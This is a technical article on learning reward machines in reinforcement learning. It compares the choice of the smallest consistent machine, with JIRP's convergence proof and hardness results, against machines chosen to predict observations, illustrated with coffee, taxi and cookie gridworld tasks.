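# Choosing the smallest reward machine that fits an agent's observed rewards

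## Reward machines, traces and rival hypotheses

A reward machine is a finite automaton that describes how an environment gives out rewards. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent often has no access to the rule behind the rewards, but it can try to recover the rule by fitting a reward machine to the events and rewards it has recorded, and then act on the fitted machine. Many machines fit the same finite record but give different rewards for sequences of events outside it. The agent works towards whatever its machine rewards, so the choice of machine determines its goal. A common choice is the machine with the fewest states.

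Agents that don't use an automaton have a similar problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for nearly the same behaviour in training, but a mouse that has learned the second goal will still run competently to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point that two goals can produce indistinguishable behaviour during training and different behaviour outside it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 neural-network agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, one goal at a time, and then put two objects in each maze.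 Training had not fixed which of the two an agent should prefer. Even so, in about 90% of held-out pairs, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents had evidently learned some preference, but it is hard to tell what goal a neural network has learned. A reward machine has the advantage of being a hypothesis written out in full, so one can compare it with rival hypotheses and see exactly where they differ.

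### Rewards that depend on history

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function, and a transition function p(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

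This assumption often fails for rewards. Much of the work on reward machines uses the same small gridworld office, the running example in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). The agent moves one cell at a time, picks up coffee by stepping on the coffee cell and delivers it by stepping on the office cell. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces one delivery. The agent starts at cell (4,6), steps left onto the coffee cell, steps back, and goes down twice to the office at (4,4), where it receives a reward of 1. If it had gone straight down from (4,6), it would have entered the office by the same last move but received 0. The reward therefore depends on the agent's history, not only on its current position and action. Such rewards are called non-Markovian, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic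 Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study of them.

Fitting a rule to a history of cells and moves is awkward, so the agent also has a labelling function, L(s, a, s′). It maps each step to a label, which is the set of named events the agent detects at that step. The labels for the delivery above are nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office, where the first label belongs to the starting cell. The labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, a condition that Parac and colleagues state explicitly. If no event marked the coffee cell, a machine with these labels as input could not distinguish the rewarded walk from the unrewarded one.

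Someone usually writes the labelling function by hand, often with access to the simulator's internal state, but this is changing. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model labels the images the agent sees. These labels contain errors, so the agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of tracking a single state. When considering which machine to adopt, it is simplest to start with labels that are given and correct.

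### The definition and the running example

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition in a convenient form. A reward machine has

- a finite set V of states, one of which, v_I, is the start state;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and a label and gives the next state;
- a reward function σ, which takes a state and a label and gives a number.

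The machine begins in v_I. When it is in state v and reads label ℓ, it outputs the reward σ(v, ℓ) and moves to δ(v, ℓ). Automata theorists call this a Mealy machine. Its states are separate from the environment's states. An environment state might be a cell of the grid, while a machine state summarizes what has happened so far. The size of a machine is its number of states.

Each episode produces a trace, which pairs the sequence of labels with the sequence of rewards received. The sample is the finite set of traces to which the agent fits a machine. A machine is consistent with the sample if it outputs the observed reward at every step of every trace, rather than only matching each episode's total.

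From here on, the example is a simplified coffee task. Its two labels are c (the agent reaches the coffee machine) and o (the agent enters the office), and traces omit steps where neither happens. The agent earns 1 for entering the office while carrying coffee, which uses up the coffee, and 0 for everything else. In the published versions the episode ends at the first delivery, but here it continues, so the agent can fetch and deliver again. The true machine, the smallest one that gives the actual reward on every label sequence, has two states: v₀ for empty hands, where it starts, and v₁ for carrying coffee. It moves from v₀ to v₁ on c and from v₁ to v₀ on o. Otherwise its state is unchanged. The reward σ(v₁, o) is 1, and the other three values of σ are 0.

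Given the label sequence o, c, o, o, the machine starts in v₀, reads o, outputs 0 and stays in v₀. It then reads c, outputs 0 and moves to v₁. There it reads the next o, outputs 1 and returns to v₀, where it reads the last o and outputs 0. A one-state machine could not produce these outputs, because it always gives the same reward for o and the task needs two different ones.

The same reasoning gives the number of states any task needs. Two histories require different machine states exactly when some continuation would earn different rewards after one than after the other. In a mining task from Corazza and colleagues, the agent must find equipment, then find ore, then carry the ore to market, where gold earns a reward of 1 and platinum earns 1.1. Their machine needs separate states for "has gold" and "has platinum", although finding either ore earns no reward at the time. Some rules need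 more memory than any finite machine has. If the agent could stockpile any number of coffees and earn 1 for each one delivered, the machine would have to keep an unbounded count, and Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that reward machines cannot do this kind of counting.

Suppose the agent does not have the true machine and has completed one episode, with labels c, o and rewards 0, 1. The true machine is consistent with this trace, but so is a one-state machine, half the size, that outputs 1 for every o and 0 for every c. This smaller machine is a proxy machine, meaning that it fits the sample but differs from the true machine on some other label sequence. Other rivals also fit, including a two-state machine that outputs 1 for every office visit after the first coffee. These three machines output different reward sequences on o, c, o, o.

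| Label read | True machine | One-state machine | Coffee-once machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| o | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The true machine and the one-state machine give the same rewards on every sequence in which the agent never enters the office without coffee. If the agent has always collected coffee first, even a thousand deliveries provide no evidence for one machine over the other.

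Planning with the two machines leads to different behaviour. Suppose the agent is back at (4,6) with γ = 0.9, and we count only the first reward. Under the true machine, the detour through the coffee cell is rewarded at the fourth move and has value 0.9³, or about 0.73, while walking straight down has value 0. Under the one-state machine, walking straight down is rewarded at the second move and has value 0.9, which is more than the detour. An agent that plans with the one-state machine therefore goes directly to the office without fetching coffee, and receives 0 reward from the environment.

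### How an agent learns with a machine

Given a reward machine, the agent can treat the pair (environment state, machine state) as its state. The reward is Markovian over these pairs because the machine state records the part of the history that affects the reward, so standard learning methods apply.

The method most closely tied to reward machines adapts Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Q-learning for reward machines keeps a separate table q_v for each machine state v. After every step, with label ℓ, it updates all of the tables, moving each q_v(s, a) towards

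σ(v, ℓ) + γ max q_δ(v, ℓ)(s′, a′).

For each machine state, the agent works out what reward the step would have earned and where the machine would have gone if it had been in that state, and learns from the result. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that reaches the office before it has any coffee. Suppose all the table entries start at 0 and α = 0.1. When the agent steps into the office without coffee, the table for v₀ stays at 0 because the visit earned nothing. The entry for the same step in the table for v₁ rises to 0.1 because the true machine outputs 1 for o in v₁, so the agent learns something about delivering coffee before it has any. With such tables, the method converges to an optimal policy for the machine it has, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

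The qualification "for the machine it has" matters because the 0.1 came from σ, and the environment gave no reward at that step. When the agent uses a guessed machine, Xu and colleagues update the current machine state's table with the observed reward and all the other tables with the machine's own outputs. A machine with wrong outputs therefore fills those other tables with values for rewards that do not exist. A machine with too few states lacks a table that the task requires. Under the one-state machine, for example, office visits with and without coffee update the same entry, so more training cannot separate them.

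The agent can catch some of these errors because it sees both the predicted and the actual rewards. A trace on which they differ is a counterexample. If the agent enters the office empty-handed and gets 0 where the one-state machine predicted 1, the trace rules out that machine. The coffee-once machine is consistent with this trace, and refuting it takes a second office visit after a single coffee. In the joint inference algorithm of Xu and colleagues, the agent adds the counterexample to its sample and fits a new smallest machine. In the procedure of *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), the agent keeps its current automaton until it finds a counterexample or learning time runs out.

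### Criteria for choosing among machines

More than one reward machine can be consistent with the same traces, so every learning method adds a criterion for choosing among them. Xu and colleagues choose a consistent machine with the fewest states, which they call an Occam's razor strategy. After the single trace c, o, this rule selects the one-state proxy.

In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) reject that criterion for settings in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They want a machine whose states help predict what the agent will observe next, and they show three machines for one task that output identical rewards but provide different amounts of useful memory. They also consider picking the machine whose optimal policy earns the most reward, which is arguably the end goal, but they judge that finding an optimal policy for each candidate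 would take too much computation.

Other methods give up exact consistency and weigh size against fit. Corazza and colleagues explain that when rewards are noisy, either no machine matches the record exactly or the matching machine becomes huge because it has to encode the noise. They accept a machine if each observed reward lies within a known tolerance of the mean that the machine assigns to it. Parac and colleagues, who deal with noisy labels, score each candidate by its length as a logic program plus a penalty for every example it fails to cover, and choose the candidate with the lowest score.

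The last option is to collect more data. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) builds on L\*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by querying chosen sequences. L\* needs to test at most n − 1 complete hypotheses, where n is the number of states in the final automaton. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use a learner that is given an expert's behaviour but no rewards or labels. They call the problem ill-posed because several machines could make the same policy optimal, and they extend trajectories step by step to rule out candidates. Some of the remaining machines lead to the same behaviour, so no such data can separate them. Among those, Shehab and colleagues again look for one with the fewest states.

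## The case for adopting the smallest consistent machine

The main argument for choosing the machine with the fewest states is a convergence theorem. Xu and colleagues prove it for their joint inference algorithm (JIRP), in which the agent replaces its machine with a new smallest one after a counterexample. If episodes are long enough, the replacements eventually stop, and the last machine gives the right reward on every label sequence that can occur in the environment. The agent then converges to an optimal policy.

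### Acting on a guess and revising it

JIRP begins with an arbitrary machine and an empty sample. If an episode produces a counterexample, the agent adds the trace to the sample, finds a smallest machine consistent with the whole sample, and starts new q-tables. Otherwise, it discards the trace and keeps its machine and q-tables.

The agent adds only counterexamples to its sample, so it may have to repeat an experience it has already had. Suppose that in the coffee task it starts from a one-state machine that outputs 0 for everything, as in the worked run in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines* (Neider, 2023). It first wanders into the office without coffee and gets 0, as the machine predicted, so it stores nothing. Later it happens to pick up coffee on the way and gets 1. It adds the trace c, o with rewards 0, 1 to the sample, and the smallest consistent machine is now the one-state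 proxy that outputs 1 for every o. The agent's first visit contradicts this machine, but the agent did not keep that trace, so it has to walk to the office without coffee again to discover the error. This soon happens, because the new machine makes that walk look best.

After the second visit, no one-state machine fits the sample, but sixteen two-state machines do if we allow only 0 and 1 as outputs. All of them move from v₀ to v₁ on c, and output 0 for o in v₀ and 1 for o in v₁. They differ in where o leads from v₀, where c and o lead from v₁, and what v₁ outputs for c. The true machine is one of the sixteen and the coffee-once machine is another. JIRP has no rule for breaking ties, so the agent takes whichever machine the search returns. If that is the coffee-once machine, the agent will keep re-entering the office after its first delivery and so refute that machine.

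Xu and colleagues add two shortcuts under which the theorem still holds. The agent can collect counterexamples over a fixed number of episodes and infer a new machine once per batch. It can also reuse the q-table of a state in the old machine for an equivalent state in the new one. Two states are equivalent if the machines, started in those states, would output the same rewards on every label sequence.

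### Searching size by size

Xu and colleagues propose finding a smallest machine with a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values for a formula's true-or-false variables that make the formula true or establishes that there are none. The solver looks for a consistent machine with k = 1 state, then k = 2, and so on. The first machine it finds is a smallest one, because it has already ruled out every smaller size.

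The formula appears in full in the work of Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*. It has three kinds of variables:

- next(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from state p to state q;
- out(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine outputs reward r when it reads ℓ in state p;
- at(λ, q) is true if the machine is in state q after reading λ, where λ is any initial part of a recorded label sequence.

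Some constraints ensure that the variables describe a machine by requiring exactly one next state and exactly one output for each pair of state and label. The rest make the machine consistent with the sample. The machine must begin in the start state. If it is in state p after the label sequence λ, and ℓ leads from p to q, then it must be in q after λ followed by ℓ. If it is in p after λ and the agent received reward r on the next label ℓ, then out(p, ℓ, r) must be true.

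For the sample with the two traces c, o (rewards 0, 1) and o (reward 0), setting k = 1 gives a single state v. The longer trace requires out(v, o, 1) to be true and the shorter one requires out(v, o, 0) to be true, but only one of them may be, so the formula has no solution. For k = 2, the formula has 24 variables, eight of each kind, and its solutions give the sixteen machines above. The true "next" and "out" variables in a solution define the machine.

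The method has been easy to adapt. Corazza and colleagues allow for noisy rewards by replacing the "out" variables with real numbers, and they also start with one state and increase the number from there. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses a solver to recover a machine from an agent's behaviour instead of its rewards. Shehab and colleagues use the solver to find the labelling function as well as the machine. Their core constraints come from pairs of trajectories that must lead to different machine states.

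### Why the revisions stop

The proof rests on a few facts about the sequence of machines the agent infers.

The chosen machines never get smaller as the sample grows. Each new sample contains the old one, so a machine that fits the new sample also fits the old one. If the new machine had fewer states than the old machine, the old machine would not have been a smallest machine for its own sample.

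The true machine outputs the rewards the environment gives, so it is consistent with every sample the agent could collect. A smallest consistent machine therefore has at most as many states as the true one.

A refuted machine never comes back. The trace that refuted it stays in the sample, and every later machine has to reproduce that trace.

A machine with n states, L labels and m possible reward values has n·m ways to fill in each of its n·L combinations of state and label, so there are (n·m)^(n·L) machines of that size. In the coffee task, this gives 4 machines with one state and 256 with two. The agent never repeats a machine and never needs a third state, so it revises its machine at most 260 times.

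Xu and colleagues let a machine output any real number, so there are infinitely many machines of each size, which leaves a small gap in the argument. Neider and colleagues close it by allowing only reward values that occur in the sample. The size bound still holds, because if the true machine has an output that the agent has not yet seen, that output belongs to a state and label that no stored trace has used, and the solver can put an allowed value there instead.

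The last machine gives the correct reward on every attainable label sequence. Suppose it gave a wrong reward on one of them. The agent takes a random action with some small probability at every step, so it has a positive chance of producing that sequence in each episode. Over unlimited episodes, the agent will produce the sequence with probability 1, and the resulting counterexample will trigger another revision, so this machine could not have been the last.

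The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity, JIRP arrives at a machine that agrees with the true machine on all attainable label sequences. This is enough for an optimal policy in the training environment, since the agent never meets any other sequence there. The final machine may output anything on unattainable sequences. The theorem also does not give a number of episodes after which the agent can be confident that its current machine is the final one.

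### How long an episode has to be

The last step of the proof assumed that the sequence exposing the error fits inside one episode. Write |M| for the number of environment states and |A| for the number of states of the true machine. Xu and colleagues require episodes of at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps.

The proof first converts the environment into an automaton that accepts exactly the attainable label sequences. Different moves can produce the same label, so this automaton must track the set of environment states the agent might be in, and |M| states have 2^|M| subsets. Each reward machine is then converted into an automaton that accepts a sequence of label and reward pairs if the machine would output those rewards. This adds one state, for sequences that already contain a wrong reward. Combining the environment automaton with each of these gives an automaton with 2^|M| · (|A|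 + 1) states for the true machine and one no larger for the agent's machine. By a textbook theorem, if two automata accept different sets of sequences, they differ on some sequence shorter than the sum of their state counts, which gives the formula.

For an office grid of 9 × 12 = 108 cells and a machine with four states, the formula gives 2^109 × 5 − 1, or about 3 × 10^33 steps. A simulator running a million steps a second would need about 10^20 years to finish one episode of that length. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their office experiment.

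This gap is mostly an artefact of the proof. The agent's cell, the state of the true machine and the state of the agent's machine can be tracked together as a triple. A shortest route to a disagreement never repeats a triple, so it has at most 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 steps. Neider and colleagues give a bound of this kind. The part of it that does not depend on their advice to the agent is |M| · (|A| + 1)², or 2,700 steps for the same grid and machine. An episode of 1,000 steps is still shorter than either bound, but in simple tasks a few labels often separate two machines, as the trace c, o, o separates the coffee-once machine from the true one.

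### What minimality contributes to the proof

Xu and colleagues call the requirement of a smallest machine crucial for convergence. They compare it to Occam's razor, citing Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015), whose *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* gives a general theory of learners that guess, receive a counterexample and guess again. Löding and colleagues prove that such a learner converges in finitely many steps if it always picks the lowest-ranked consistent hypothesis in some ranking, provided that each hypothesis has only finitely many others ranked at or below it. Ranking automata by their number of states meets this condition, but so does trying all the hypotheses in any fixed order, so they conclude that simplicity "is not the technical reason for convergence".

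The JIRP proof supports this if we replace "size" with "place in the list". The agent never moves back in the list, because a bigger sample only rules out more machines. It never moves past the true machine, which always fits the sample. Since it also never returns to a refuted machine, it eventually stops revising.

The list could begin with every seven-state machine and only then go on to machines with one state, two states and so on. In the coffee task, the agent would settle on a seven-state machine, since a two-state rule can also be written with five spare states, and that machine would be right on every attainable sequence. Minimality keeps the number of candidates finite, but so would many other rules. If the agent knew in advance that the true machine had at most ten states, picking any consistent machine of up to ten states, in any order, would also converge. The theorem therefore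 provides no evidence that small machines are more likely to be true.

A rote learner that stores its counterexamples in a tree and predicts 0 for everything else also stops making mistakes eventually, at least within episodes of 1,000 steps, because there are finitely many label sequences and each refuted guess adds a new one to the tree. But with two labels there are about 10^301 sequences of 1,000 labels, compared with the 260 candidate machines that an agent using JIRP could go through in the coffee task. Ranking by size makes the number of possible wrong guesses depend on the size of the true machine and not on the length of an episode. This is a good reason to try small machines first if the rules that people write for rewards tend to be small, which is an empirical question outside the scope of the proof.

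Corazza and colleagues give two practical reasons for wanting a minimal machine. The agent converges faster with it, and people can read it more easily. A smaller machine speeds up convergence by leaving the agent less to learn, since each machine state adds a q-table of 432 entries on the office grid with four actions. Unlike the convergence theorem, these reasons are specific to small machines, but they only support choosing a small machine among those that are right, and don't help determine which ones are right.

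### The cost of finding the smallest machine

The search is also computationally hard. Given a sample and a number k, deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete. Xu and colleagues derive this from a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1978. Checking a proposed machine against the sample is quick, but a method that always found one in polynomial time would mean that every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time (P = NP).

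The convergence proof would still hold if the agent used a machine that is nearly the smallest. Suppose a method always found a consistent machine with at most m² states, where m is the number of states in the smallest one. Since m never exceeds |A|, the agent's machines would never exceed |A|² states, so there would still be finitely many candidates and the revisions would still stop. But Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent automaton with at most m^c states, for any constant c.

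Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) sharpened this result in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*. Let n be the total length of the strings in the sample, and let ε be any small positive constant. They show that it is NP-hard to distinguish samples that some automaton with n^ε states fits from samples that need at least n^(1−ε) states. For n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, those sizes are about 4 and about 250,000 states. A tree that stores the whole sample needs on the order of n states, so in the worst case no efficient method is guaranteed to do much better than storing the sample.

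These results concern automata that accept or reject whole strings, and the sample may include the classification of a long string but not of its prefixes. An agent has more information because it sees a reward after every label. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that this extra information doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

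Their proof starts from graph colouring, the problem of giving each vertex of a graph one of K colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The simplest form of the construction, adapted from a 2020 paper by Chenyi Zhang, has one label for each vertex and one for each edge. If an edge joins vertices 1 and 2, the sample contains a trace of vertex 1 followed by the edge, with a final reward of 1, and a trace of vertex 2 followed by the same edge, with a final reward of 0. The machine must therefore be in different states after the two vertices, but vertices that no edge joins can share a state. The states the machine needs after reading a vertex correspond to the colours the graph needs, so a fast way to find smallest machines would also be a fast way to colour graphs.

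Dumitru and colleagues rewrite this construction with only two labels and join all the traces into one long run. They separate the traces with long blocks of zeros, which force any small machine back to the same state, much as a new episode would. Finding a smallest reward machine is therefore NP-complete even for a single episode with two labels and two reward values. With several episodes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a machine within any polynomial ratio of the smallest size, unless P = NP. They leave open whether a good approximation exists for a single episode.

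An algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin finds a smallest automaton in polynomial time if the sample is complete enough, for instance if it covers every label sequence up to a sufficient length. An agent can't rely on having such a sample, because its policy and its surroundings determine which traces it collects. Worst-case results are also a poor guide to typical small tasks, where a solver may finish in seconds. Still, Xu and colleagues judge that the solver-based search does not scale to large problems, and they replaced it with a faster method in their experiments.

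### State merging and the JIRP experiments

The replacement is adapted from RPNI (Regular Positive Negative Inference), a classic algorithm for learning automata. It first builds a tree with one state for every initial part of every trace in the sample. It then tries to merge pairs of states and keeps each merge that leaves the machine consistent with the sample. When no more merges are possible, it sends any missing transition to an extra sink state with a fixed output. It runs in time polynomial in the sample size.

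The two coffee traces are again c, o with rewards 0, 1, and o with reward 0. Their tree has four states: the root, the state after c, the state after c, o, and the state after o. Merging the state after c with the root fails, because the merged state would have to output both 0 and 1 on o. Merging each of the other two states with the root works and leaves the same two states as the true machine. But the traces never include a second c in a row, so that transition goes to a sink, which adds a third state although two are enough. An agent that steps on the coffee cell twice in a row enters the sink, and nothing it does there changes the reward.

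Because a merged machine can be larger than the true one, the bound on the number of candidates no longer holds. Xu and colleagues say their guarantee fails with this method, though they report that the policies usually still converge to optimal ones. They tested the method in three settings.

In the first, a vehicle drives through a residential area. It must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection when on an ordinary road, and must not stop when on a priority road. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination without breaking these rules. The second setting is the 9 × 12 office, where each move has a 5% chance of slipping to either side. It has four tasks, such as delivering coffee to the office and then fetching another for the front desk. The third is a 21 × 21 grid modelled on the game Minecraft, with four crafting tasks. To build a bridge, for example, the agent collects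 wood, iron and more wood, in that order, and then uses a factory.

| Setting | Steps per episode | JIRP reached optimal policies within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 100 | 100,000 steps | near-zero reward for up to 2 million steps |
| Office | 1,000 | 150,000 steps | 60% of optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft | 400 | 400,000 steps | 50% of optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

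The experiments compared JIRP with two baselines, running each method ten times. One baseline was Q-learning with an added yes-or-no record of which labels the agent had met. Such a record cannot show whether the agent visited the office before or after it picked up coffee. The other was a hierarchical method in which a high-level controller chooses the next subtask and neural networks carry it out. Neider and colleagues note that such methods may never find an optimal policy, even when given the full reward machine. A 2020 conference version by Xu and colleagues included a third baseline, which JIRP also outperformed.

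The large margins are evidence that learning a reward machine works better than using a cruder form of memory. The experiments do not test whether the smallest machine is a better choice than one with a state or two more, because none of the baselines fitted a consistent machine by another criterion, and JIRP did not search for an exactly smallest one.

In the vehicle task, the agent drove correctly even though its final machine in a typical run differed from the true machine. Xu and colleagues state that the two are equivalent on all attainable label sequences, so no episode on those roads could have revealed the difference.

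### Tests of exact search

Neider and colleagues ran the exact search. Their algorithm extends JIRP with advice from a person. Each piece of advice is an automaton that marks the label sequences that might earn a positive reward. The solver looks for a smallest machine consistent with the sample and compatible with the advice. If a trace contradicts a piece of advice, the agent drops that piece. Without advice, the algorithm is JIRP with a satisfiability solver.

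The main task was to visit places b, d, b and g in the office in that order. Over 30 runs without advice, the median agent needed 454,500 steps to converge and 149 seconds of computation to infer machines. It inferred only 6.1 machines on average, so exact search is practical on a task of this size. Telling the agent that a reward requires visiting b at some point cut the medians to 307,500 steps and 13.9 seconds. Giving it the full order cut them to 142,500 steps and half a second. This fits the earlier point about rankings, since size gives the agent a workable order in which to try machines and even partial knowledge of the task gives it a much better one.

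Corazza and colleagues found that their own algorithm performed as well as JIRP and a third variant on a version of their mining task without noise. All three algorithms look for a smallest machine, so this comparison also did not test that criterion against another.

The second task of Neider and colleagues is a harder case for preferring small machines. A taxi has to pick up a passenger at location A and carry them to location B, but the agent's state does not show whether the passenger is on board. One of the labels, f, occurs when the taxi is at B with the passenger. The smallest consistent machine outputs 1 on f and 0 otherwise. It gives the correct rewards for every attainable label sequence, so no trace contradicted it, and the agent kept the first machine it inferred. However, the agent never reached the optimal reward. JIRP's convergence theorem does not cover this case, because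 it assumes that the agent's state is enough to predict the effects of its actions.

The agent did reach the optimal reward when the advice mentioned label a, which occurs when the taxi is at A and the passenger is no longer waiting there. The smallest machine compatible with that advice has one more state, which the machine enters when a occurs. The extra state doesn't change the rewards the machine predicts on attainable sequences, but it lets the agent remember that it has picked up the passenger.

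## The case for a machine that predicts observations as well as rewards

The taxi agent failed with a machine that predicted rewards correctly but kept no record of the passenger. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by choosing a machine for the memory it gives the agent rather than for its small size. Toro Icarte and colleagues extended the work in 2021 with better search methods.

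### The cookie domain

The main example is a small building with three rooms off a hallway. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in either the green room or the blue room. The agent eats the cookie by reaching it, which earns a reward of 1, and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating, the old cookie disappears and a new one appears at random. There is no cookie at the start, and the agent sees only the room it is in.

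The usual model for such a setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the ordinary model a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each environment state. The agent receives the observation but not the state. In the cookie domain, the state includes the cookie's location, which the agent observes only when it is in the same room. The agent chooses its action based on both the observation and the machine state.

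The labels record which room the agent is in, whether a cookie is there, whether the agent has just pressed the button and whether it has just eaten. Because eating is one of the labeled events, a one-state machine that outputs 1 for eating and 0 otherwise is the true machine and gives the correct reward on every label sequence. Toro Icarte and colleagues call it the naive machine.

With this machine, the agent's choice depends only on what it currently sees. It has to enter the green room from the hallway cell outside the door. If the room is empty and the agent comes back out, it is on the same cell with the same observation, so a fixed rule sends it back in. The same thing happens at the door of the button room. Choosing at random would eventually break the loop but waste many steps.

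A machine with three states is enough for optimal behaviour. In the first state the agent should press the button, and in the second it should try the blue room. If that room is empty, the machine enters the third state, in which the agent should go to the green room. The "perfect" machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. The table follows both machines when the agent tries the green room first.

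| What the agent does | Three-state machine | Four-state machine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| presses the button | try blue | green or blue | 0 |
| finds the green room empty | try blue | in blue | 0 |
| sees a cookie in the blue room | try blue | in blue | 0 |
| eats it | press button | no cookie | 1 |

After the second row, the cookie must be in the blue room, but only the four-state machine records this. The omission doesn't harm the agent's behaviour, since "try blue" is the right instruction either way, but it makes the three-state machine worse at predicting what the agent will find.

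The labels also affect how much memory the smallest machine provides. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, used the four-state machine to generate the rewards in their own version of the domain. That version had labels for seeing a cookie or crumbs, but none for eating. An agent that stays in the room after eating sees the crumbs again but earns nothing more, so one state is no longer enough. The query-based algorithm L\* recovered the four-state machine in all ten trials, in about one second each.

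### Perfect reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a perfect machine by its predictions. Write oₜ, aₜ and rₜ for the observation, action and reward at step t, and xₜ for the machine's state. A machine is perfect for a POMDP and a labelling function if, for every history that any policy could produce,

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ).

In other words, the agent can predict the next observation and reward as well from its current observation and machine state as from its full history.

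They prove two theorems about such machines. One concerns the agent's beliefs, where a belief is a probability distribution over the environment states the agent might be in, given its history. If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, a perfect machine exists. The proof builds a machine with one state per belief. The agent can have four beliefs about the cookie's location (no cookie, an even chance of either room, certainly in the green room, certainly in the blue room), which correspond to the four states above. If the agent could instead hear the cookie faintly from the hallway, and each listen shifted the odds a little, there could be infinitely many beliefs and the theorem would not apply.

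As stated in 2019, this theorem guarantees that the machine exists for *some* labelling function. The proof uses a separate event for every pair of action and observation, far more detail than a typical set of labels contains. There may therefore be no perfect machine for the labels an agent is given.

The other theorem is that if the machine is perfect, an optimal policy over pairs of observation and machine state is also optimal for the POMDP. The pair predicts the future as well as the full history does, so a policy that used the full history could not do better.

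### Scoring a machine by its predictions

Fitting a probability model for every candidate machine would be expensive, especially if the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a cheaper test, which only considers which labels can follow which. They run a candidate on all the recorded traces. For each machine state u and label σ, N(u, σ) is the set of labels that ever came next when the machine had just read σ and was in u. They then look for the machine that minimizes

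the sum of log |N(u, σ)| over all steps of all traces,

where u and σ are the machine state and label at each step, and the machine may have at most u_max states. The logarithm comes from treating every label in N(u, σ) as equally likely. The label that actually came next then has probability 1/|N(u, σ)|, and the machine with the lowest sum gives the record the highest probability.

When the agent is about to leave the hallway, the one-state machine allows five possible next labels: the button room, and the green and blue rooms, each with or without a cookie. The penalty for that step is log 5, or about 1.61. The four-state machine allows the same five labels when the cookie could be in either room, but only three in each of its other states. When there is no cookie, for example, the agent can only enter the button room or one of two empty rooms, so the penalty is log 3, or about 1.10. The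 three-state machine falls between the other two because it still allows five labels after the agent has found the green room empty.

With unlimited traces from a policy that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the cap minimizes the search objective. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an imperfect machine can minimize it too, using a world in which a hidden force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up. A button switches the force off. A perfect machine needs one state for each setting of the force, but pressing the button changes only how likely the agent is to reach the cookie, not which labels are possible, so the search may not find that machine.

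The sum also leaves out rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues choose the machine's states and transitions first, then set each reward output to the average recorded reward for that machine state and label. This can go wrong in the coffee task. The agent can visit the coffee machine or the office whether or not it is carrying coffee, so both states of the true reward machine allow the same next labels, and a one-state reward machine has the same sum. If 60% of the recorded office visits earned a reward, the one-state machine would output 0.6 for every visit. One remedy is to add an event for receiving a reward and to keep the steps on which nothing happens. Then "reward received" could not be the next event for an agent walking around without coffee, and the two-state machine would have a lower sum.

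### Revising after an unpredicted observation

JIRP replaces its machine only when the machine predicts a reward incorrectly, which the naive cookie machine never does. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore use a different test for when to replace the machine. Their agent takes 200,000 random steps, fits a machine to the resulting traces and starts learning a policy. If it later sees a label outside N(u, σ), it adds the current trace to the sample and searches again for a machine.

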